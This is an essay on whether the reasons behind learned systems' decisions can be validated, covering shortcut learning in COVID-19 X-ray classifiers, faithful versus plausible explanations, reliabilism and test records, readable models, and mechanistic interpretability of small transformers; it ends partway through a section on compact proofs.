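# Whether an AI's Reasons Can Be Validated When They Differ from Human Reasoning

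## What it means to validate a machine's reasons

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Such systems help to read medical scans, score loan applicants and predict reoffending, and they can reach correct answers through steps, features or concepts that no person would use. Validating a system's reason for a decision means establishing both that the reason led the system to the decision and that it supports the decision. Either can be true without the other, but people often take evidence for one as evidence for both.

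Most learned systems in current use are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical functions arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into numbers for the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights in those functions until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule.

### A chest X-ray and three questions

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they relied on. They assembled the data in a common way, with 408 positive images from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and on websites, and about 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. They then computed saliency maps, which colour each region of an image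 by how much it contributed to the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the small marker that distinguishes the patient's left side from the right, or the image edges, or the diaphragm, where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19.

Suppose a doctor receives a flag like this, with the diaphragm highlighted. Did the system raise the flag because of that region? Is the region relevant to the disease? Could the doctor answer either question?

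The map had only indicated where to look, so DeGrave and colleagues settled by experiment whether the side marker drove the decision. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker style common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less.

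The marker has no bearing on disease. Its style differed between the two collections, and since every positive image came from one and every negative image from the other, the style predicted the label. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the cases a system is tested on and the cases it is later used on.

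The diaphragm is a harder case. DeGrave and colleagues thought it probably reflected patient positioning, which seems likely, but radiologists' not looking at a region is weak evidence that it contains no diagnostic information. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) reports that networks given the whole image scored higher than networks given only the lungs. It concludes that the higher-scoring networks were unreliable for real use because their maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. That may well be correct, but the maps alone do not establish it. Performance at another hospital is better evidence, but it is not conclusive, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some irrelevant cues, including patient positioning, carried over from one dataset to the other.

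The doctor is in a worse position than the researchers, with only one image and one map and no way to swap anything, and can only judge whether the map looks sensible. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested how useful that check is, over 303,768 decisions for each of two networks at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. On a benchmark set from Stanford, the peak of the better network's map fell inside the diseased area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked. They also scored how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this score separated the better network's right flags from its wrong ones no better than chance (0.484, where chance is 0.5). In Hanoi it did somewhat better (0.618). The maps for wrong flags usually looked as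 anatomically plausible as those for right ones. No radiologists read the maps, so the study does not show how doctors would have judged them.

### Operative and justifying reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a distinction from the philosophy of action that applies here, between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity still favours the tax, but it is not her reason for introducing it.

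A learned system's operative reason is what actually led it to its decision. A justifying reason is a consideration that supports the decision, whether or not the system used it. Justifying reasons vary in strength, and other considerations can outweigh them. For example, a clouded lung is evidence of COVID-19 but does not settle the diagnosis.

Calling a reason "operative" claims less than calling it "motivating". A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, which presupposes someone who considers it. The encyclopedia also describes reasons that explain an action without motivating it. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity, while the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. An operative reason need only explain, so the term leaves open whether machines have reasons in any richer sense.

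A correct output does not show that the two kinds of reason coincide. The encyclopedia describes a person who sees a stopped clock showing five and leaves for an appointment when it happens to be five. On one contested view, the fact that it was five did not guide that person, who got lucky. A network that flags a sick patient because of the side marker is correct by luck in much the same way, but it can keep being correct for as long as the images come from the same two sources.

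### Faithful and plausible explanations

People usually learn the operative reason, if at all, through an explanation. A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after the decision is made, either by a separate method or by the system itself. Examples include saliency maps and paragraphs generated by a second program trained to imitate human-written explanations.

A chain of thought is the written working that a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, gives before its answer. This working does not necessarily show what produced the answer, even though it comes first.

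Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep two virtues of an explanation apart. A faithful explanation states the operative reason. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Crossing faithfulness with the quality of the reason gives four combinations:

| | The operative reason supports the decision | The operative reason does not support it |
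| --- | --- | --- |
| **Faithful explanation** | Clouded lung tissue raised the COVID-19 score, and the map lights up that tissue. | The side marker raised the score, and the map lights up the marker. |
| **Unfaithful explanation** | A text classifier weighs the right words, and the explanation lists words picked at random. | A reoffending score rests on the defendant's address, and the explanation cites earlier convictions. |

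The random-words example adapts a case that Jacovi and Goldberg invented. Their imaginary system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these explanations because the nicer-looking ones accompany the right answers, but none of the explanations reflects the system's reasoning. Better decisions therefore don't show that an explanation is faithful. The reoffending-score example adapts their case of a judge who believes that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

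When a machine's reasons are familiar, a faithful explanation of a bad reason is useful because a person can see the fault and discard the decision. A person can't do this when the reasons are unfamiliar. If the diaphragm did carry a sign of disease that no textbook lists, a faithful map of it would look the same to the doctor as a faithful map of a shortcut, and an unfaithful map that highlighted the lungs would look better than either.

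Nor can people judge faithfulness by inspection. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers test for it indirectly, and the two authors found three assumptions beneath the tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning about them is similar.
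- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

If the third assumption holds, erasing the regions that a map marks as important should change the decision. Swapping the side markers was a test of this type. Jacovi and Goldberg did not claim that the assumptions are true, and the X-ray case shows why the first needs care. A network that relied on markers and one that relied on lungs could make the same decision on almost every image from the original two sources. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every method to fail a strict test in some cases, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning process and so loses information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

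### Opacity, and four ways of being alien

An engineer can print out every weight in a network and still not know why it flagged a patient. The network is then opaque to the engineer. Later writers most often cite the definition of opacity from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. In this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. He used "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

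Humphreys's definition depends on what counts as "relevant". He noted that one mathematician may need a step of a proof that another finds trivial, and that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it. Someone who accepts a network because of its track record is in effect denying that its inner steps are relevant. Later writers have adjusted the definition. The philosopher Claus Beisbart defines opacity by how difficult it is for people to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise, and Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limits of the person.

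An alien reason is an operative reason that people would not use, could not perceive, have no concept for, or would find too long to follow. These cases call for different remedies.

Sometimes the steps are familiar, but there are too many of them. Every multiplication inside a network is ordinary arithmetic, but a person would run out of time trying to follow them all. In these cases, it helps to have a way to check the steps without reading each one.

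Other reasons rest on features that people cannot perceive, or at least do not notice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of two large systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% from the other. Ranking the pooled images by hospital system alone therefore put a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia about 86% of the time. These results don't establish whether a trained person could learn to see the same cues. Researchers can study such cues with instruments and experiments, by altering the image and measuring how the output changes.

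A reason may also involve a concept with no human name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts and propose new words for the machine's. That works only if people can grasp the concept once they have the word. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for those that cannot be translated at all, and treats it as a conjecture that few of them matter to how models behave. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that researchers could locate such a concept inside a model, measure when it is active and change behaviour by manipulating it without being able to say what it represents. They would then know that the reason affected the model's behaviour, but their only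 evidence that it was a good reason would be its track record. The paper argues formally that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. This allows for untranslatable concepts, but the paper accepts that whether trained models use any is an empirical question.

Lastly, a system may combine known ideas in ways no person would. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on research directions that are scientifically coherent but unlikely to come from existing research communities. This is the mildest form of alien reasoning, since people can assess the idea by ordinary argument and experiment once someone has stated it.

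### Calibrated and warranted trust

The doctor has to act on the flag or set it aside, usually without resolving any of this. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject what it can do. For a system that gives advice, the corresponding errors are overreliance, accepting its wrong advice, and underreliance, rejecting its right advice. Calibrated trust, which matches the system's trustworthiness, avoids both. Lee and See observed that trust guides reliance most when a complete understanding is impractical, as it normally is with an opaque system.

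*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) says that a person who trusts a system accepts being vulnerable to its decisions and believes that it will keep to some contract, stated or implied. Correctness is one such contract. The paper gives the example of a classifier that is right half of the time. If an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of cases, the user can sensibly trust it on those cases, although its accuracy has not changed. Trust in correctness therefore depends on knowing what separates the system's right answers from its wrong ones, which the saliency maps mostly failed to show.

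Their notion of warranted trust adds the condition that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A doctor who relies on a sound classifier because its maps look attractive has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason, and would go on trusting the classifier if it got worse. Warranted trust can come from the system's observable reasoning or from its external behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure whether explanations bring people closer to warranted trust.

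### Six answers

People have given six main answers to the doctor's problem. Some hold that a tested record of performance is enough, however the system reaches its answers. Others insist on examining the system's inner workings to find the reason behind a decision before anyone relies on the system. If a decision can be written as a proof, a machine can check each step without anyone having to understand the argument. A rival model could also question the system and be rewarded for exposing its errors. People may also be able to learn the machine's concepts, so that its reasons are no longer foreign to them. The last answer is that nobody can validate a machine's reasons, because humans cannot understand them or because there are none.

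## The view that a tested record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used that history to defend opaque systems in medicine. He argued that doctors can responsibly prescribe a treatment that has done well in careful trials, and that they can rely on a learned system on the same terms. If he is right, the doctor with the flagged X-ray does not need to know whether the diaphragm carries any sign of disease, only how often such flags are correct.

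### The comparison with medicines

London thought that a theory of why a treatment works often deserves less confidence than a trial of whether it works. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this easily understood explanation was wrong, but patients had already suffered because surgeons relied on it. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would also harm patients.

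He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which researchers had confirmed its accuracy. To establish that record, developers would test the system on several datasets that reflect real clinics, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it once it was in use.

In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, a critical survey of arguments against requiring explanations, Buijsman (2023) objects that London compares the wrong things. A doctor who does not know how lithium steadies a patient's mood can still explain the decision to prescribe it, by citing trials and experience with similar patients. Lithium is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic system makes decisions or helps to make them. This difference is real, but a defender of London could reply that a doctor who acts on a system's flag can also cite a record, for example that 97 of the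 last 100 such flags were correct. That record is a reason to believe the flag, although it contains no information about this patient's lungs.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out another difference, which seems more damaging. Aspirin works the same way from one decade to the next, while many learned systems change as they take in new data. So although old trials of aspirin still apply to the drug sold today, a hospital may learn little about this year's software from a trial of last year's version.

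### Computational reliabilism

London's argument needs to explain why past success justifies believing the next result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, took an explanation from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman. In Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He used the example of an espresso machine, where a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

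Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They accepted Humphreys's point that no person can check every step of a large computation, and concluded that the justification has to come from outside it. A researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

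- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and look for results on which all of them agree.
- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques that went into the program.
- **Expert knowledge**, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

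Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the country into a grid of populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although in the second, 5–10% more of the population fell ill. Since the models were built so differently, the agreement on timing probably did not come from a quirk of either.

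These sources are weaker when the program is a learned system. Nobody wrote a model of the disease for the network to solve, so verification can show only that the code trains and runs the network as intended. If several networks learned from the same images, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between the two epidemic models, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

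In Goldman's theory, a person can hold a justified belief without knowing that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek, by contrast, require a researcher who relies on a verification procedure to be able to give reasons for trusting it, though they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* builds on their theory and argues that people accountable for a system's mistakes must likewise assess its trustworthiness rather than assume it, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

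Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They imagine a system, "dose-AI", that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even if nobody can say how the system calculated it. They also accept that reliability depends on where a system is used, noting that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

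### What a clean test shows

A tester can use statistics to measure how much reliability a plain test record provides, although Durán and Formanek do not try to measure this for any of their sources of evidence. Suppose a system gets 3,000 out of 3,000 independent test cases right. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. For a test with no errors, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of cases, a formula statisticians call the rule of three.

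| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Time needed at 200 cases a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 months |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 41 years |

A single error in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this system is safe. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass about one time in twenty, so a company that tried twenty such systems could expect one to pass.

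The limit also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Imagine a network that fails on every image from one type of portable scanner and no others. At the test hospital, one image in 2,000 comes from such a scanner, so the network's error rate is 0.05%, and it has about a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. At another hospital, one image in 20 comes from such a scanner, so the error rate is 5%, fifty times the limit the test seemed to establish. Testing more cases from the first hospital would measure the error rate more precisely only for that hospital.

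Similarly, if only 30 of a single hospital's 3,000 patients were children, a clean record puts an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate for children. A doctor treating a child should use that figure, not the overall one.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine this kind of generalisation. Testers can include more hospitals, but hospitals differ in countless ways, so testers need some idea of which differences affect the system. DeGrave and colleagues knew to swap the side markers because the saliency maps had highlighted them. A tester who knows the operative reason can see where a system with a good record is likely to fail, even if they care only about the record.

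### A classifier with good numbers that a reliabilist rejects

The newest version of the theory requires much more than a good test score. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence for reliability into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, scientific practice with computers, and the social processes that lead a community to regard something as reliable.

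Durán tests the theory on a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where chance is 0.5. Durán reads this as getting about 95% of faces right, but it is the probability that the network ranks a random face from one group above a random face from the other. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first network had found a real pattern in the photographs rather than just memorising them.

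Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable. He argues that high predictive accuracy does not guarantee truth, since Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. He also observes that developers can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

That verdict seems right, but it relies on more than the network's test score. Someone who rejects the network despite its score has to judge whether the pattern it found could have anything to do with criminality, and that is a judgement about its reasons. A reliabilist can make this judgement from outside, using what scientists already know about faces and crime, but there may be no such knowledge about a reason that is alien to us.

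### Whether explanations would add anything

Some defenders of opaque systems argue that explanations are unnecessary or do not deliver what people want from them. Durán and Jongsma offer a regress argument. If an engineer uses a second program to explain the first, and it produces a persuasive heat map, people still need a reason to believe that the map describes the first program correctly. The second program then needs an explanation too, and so on.

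Buijsman replies that most explanation tools are not themselves learned systems, and that many of them correctly describe part of a system's behaviour, though they leave a lot out. Experiments can also avoid the regress. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers and watched the output change, and they did not need a second opaque program to interpret the result. The regress argument therefore counts against taking a heat map at face value, but not against every method of finding an operative reason. Durán and Jongsma themselves would include transparency among the signs of reliability. In one passage they call it necessary, which, as Véliz and colleagues point out, is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

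In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the purposes for which people want explanations can usually be met by other means. In Buijsman's summary of her argument, people who want justified beliefs can appeal to reliability, and people worried about discrimination can examine the training data and compare outcomes between groups. For people who want help when a system and a person disagree, Krishnan suggests finding out which features each used. If the two agree despite using different features, each independently supports the other's conclusion.

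Buijsman largely accepts her point about discrimination but doubts the one about disagreement. Two doctors can look at the same shadow on a scan and draw opposite conclusions. Learning that both looked at the shadow won't settle the matter, so they would ask each other for their reasons. Similarly, he argues that software can warn that a patient is unlike the training data, but it can't show whether the system has handled that patient sensibly. He does not claim to have shown that explanations are required, and he suspects that whether they help people spot mistakes is partly an empirical question.

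The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge what they can't write down. For example, they can tell good driving from bad without being able to list the rules. This answer works well for familiar reasons but doesn't help much with alien ones, because people have neither the rules nor the practised judgement to assess them. In those cases, the tested record may be all they have to go on.

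### Whether people meet the standard

Defenders of opaque systems also ask why machines should have to give their true reasons when people often can't. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the classic evidence. In one study, researchers asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually all said no.

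In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. When asked why, they said it was the best-known brand or their mothers used it, and hardly ever mentioned the words. In a further experiment, people judged a job applicant and reported which facts about her had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the task. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their own behaviour much as an observer would. They accepted that such reports are accurate when the real cause is plausible.

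Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. People justify their decisions by citing beliefs, aims and considerations, and nobody asks them to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations at the same level should be enough for machines. This doesn't quite support the view that a record is enough, because machines would still have to give reasons of some kind.

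Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and automated transport is one area where they think this matters. There are practical reasons to agree. If a driving system brakes for no apparent reason, engineers can inspect it, change it and test it again, which they can't do with a human driver. The same fault may also be present in every car that runs the software.

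A different reply is that people have a lot in common. A British driving examiner passes a learner after about forty minutes on the road. This small sample is enough because the examiner already knows a great deal about people in general. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat, and everyone drives worse when tired. The examiner would learn far less from forty minutes in a driverless car, because the car may classify what it detects differently. The stockings study is consistent with this reply. The shoppers were wrong about their reasons, but they were wrong in the same direction, and a shopkeeper who knew about the effect could have predicted it. People's similarities make their errors easier to anticipate, so a learned system needs much wider testing before we can be as confident in it.

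### Outcomes that come late, rarely or never

A record can only include outcomes that someone has observed. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that learns, correctly, that patients living near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers, so it favours a severe diagnosis for those patients when a scan is ambiguous. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system still favours a severe diagnosis, and some patients have surgery to remove tumours that would never have harmed them.

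These errors would not show up in the record. A patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like one whom the operation saved. Lenders have the same problem, since they never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's signs of reliability, can reveal overtreatment. London's version of the view handles this better than Durán and Jongsma's, because he asked for trials that measure patients' health. But a trial compares groups, so it would not show which patients had needless surgery, and hospitals would have to repeat it as conditions change.

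Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. At 200 cases a day, it would take 41 years to build a clean record long enough to rule out a one-in-a-million error, and by then the patients, the scanners and probably the software would have changed. An average also counts a trivial mistake the same as a catastrophic one. Humphreys has objected that a statistically insignificant error can still be serious enough to justify no longer calling a system reliable.

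Durán and Formanek recognise that data can be scarce. In climate science, they write, expert knowledge often has to carry more weight than validation. Experts can take on that role because climate simulations rest on physics they understand, but they could not do the same for a learned system whose reasons they cannot follow.

### Decisions that someone has to justify

Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it. In their example, a system detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to be safe. Even when a prediction is perfectly reliable, doctors and patients still have to weigh the risks together.

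This division of labour works as long as the system provides only facts, but Véliz and colleagues doubt that it always will. A recommendation for chemotherapy may depend on a built-in judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If the patient and the doctor can't see that judgement, they can't disagree with it, however accurate the system's predictions are.

Accuracy is also a poor answer to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a court denies a prisoner parole based on a score that is right 95% of the time. The prisoner wants to know whether the score is wrong in this case, which the accuracy rate doesn't show. The prisoner may also object to the reason behind the score, such as a home address, even if addresses do predict reoffending. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not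 against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who makes the final decision can at least be asked to defend it.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) states that under European and American rules for medical software, developers are now expected to show how a system reached a decision as well as how accurate it is. The paper's system does this for genetic variants, which are differences in a person's DNA. It applies a list of rules in order, and the first rule that fits decides the outcome. It searched more than 5.6 million variants in a benchmark dataset and selected 55 that were more likely to cause harm. An auditor can look up which rule selected each of these variants and what kind of evidence that rule used. This is possible because the system, unlike a neural network,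 uses rules written in a form that people can read.

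## The view that reasons must be read from the system's inner workings

Some people think every important decision should be as open to inspection as the decisions made by Bouzinier and colleagues' system. They believe only the computation itself shows why a system reached a decision, so a test record or a post hoc explanation is not enough.

People who hold this view disagree about how to examine the computation. Some would build only models simple enough to read. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers determine which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out.

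### Building models that people can read

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She observes that an "explanation" of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

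A model that imitates another may use different features even if their outputs always agree. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it possible that COMPAS uses only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. In that case, ProPublica's model would summarise the scores accurately but give the wrong reason for them.

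The COMPAS formula is secret and needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of these incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin reports that COMPAS was no more accurate than this list of rules, which a learning algorithm produced:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
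- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

With a readable model, a defendant can see which rule applied, check the facts, and argue that nobody should be held in jail for being a young man. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models wherever a readable one performs equally well. As of 2018, she had not come across a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model.

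She expects readable models to exist for many problems because many different models can usually fit a limited set of data with almost the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large enough, it probably contains a simple model. This seems plausible for tables of meaningful facts such as age and earlier offences. But the argument also implies that models can predict equally well for different reasons, so we cannot learn why an opaque model made its decisions by finding a readable one.

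Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and then add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A doctor could see that such a network had matched a side marker, but the network learns its measure of similarity, which may be hard to understand.

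Rudin's approach mostly avoids alien reasons rather than validating them. She argues that a readable model might find the same hidden patterns as an opaque one, but only if its designer has allowed for patterns of that kind. Designers can't allow for a pattern that nobody has a concept for. There is also no readable substitute for a large language model.

### A network that adds by turning angles

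Mechanistic interpretability starts instead with the system's inner workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the field's main assumption that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The clearest example so far is a network that does arithmetic.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. Most language models are also transformers. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all of the others right too.

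Nanda and colleagues found that a network that was not given a method for addition turns each number into angles. At frequency 14, one of those it uses, each step of 1 is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°, so 3 becomes 133.8° and 4 becomes 178.4°. These add up to 312.2°, the angle for 7.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry. If *w* is the size of one step, then

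cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and a similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 3 + 4, the answer 7 leaves an angle of zero. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 leaves 113 steps, which is exactly 14 full turns, so it also scores 1.

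A single frequency allows near misses. At frequency 14, the answer 15 scores 0.998 for 3 + 4, because it is eight steps away from 7 and eight steps make almost a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. If they all count equally, which is a simplification, three of the possible answers to 3 + 4 score as follows:

| Answer *c* | Frequency 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
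| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Since 113 is prime, a wrong answer never leaves a whole number of turns at any of these frequencies, so the right answer always has the highest total. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can prove this without trusting the network, so the method is valid even though no person adds this way.

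Nanda and colleagues also had to show that the network used it. They did this mainly by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss, an error score that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answer. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

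They ran a similar test on the network's 512 middle neurons. According to their account, only ten patterns of activity matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The account is still an approximation, since the formula explains 95% of the variation in the output scores and 79 of the neurons did not closely fit a single frequency.

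Nanda and colleagues could also measure the angle method building up inside the network from about round 1,400 of training, long before test results showed it. For roughly the first 10,000 rounds, the network did well on the pairs it had seen and badly on the rest, so a tester would have concluded that it had only memorised answers.

People have both recovered and validated this alien method, but addition is an unusually favourable case because mathematics already fully explains why the method works. If researchers traced a COVID-19 flag to a pattern in the diaphragm just as carefully, they would know why the system raised the flag, but they would still need medical evidence that the pattern is related to the disease.

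Researchers also need the right mathematics to recognise a method. Networks that learn to multiply on a clock of, say, 113 hours had seemed much messier than those that add, because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple method, in which the network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network that appears unreadable may therefore use a readable method that nobody has thought to look for.

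### From an account to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how to turn an account of this kind into a guarantee about a model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number they attend to most. They used this account to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy from its weights.

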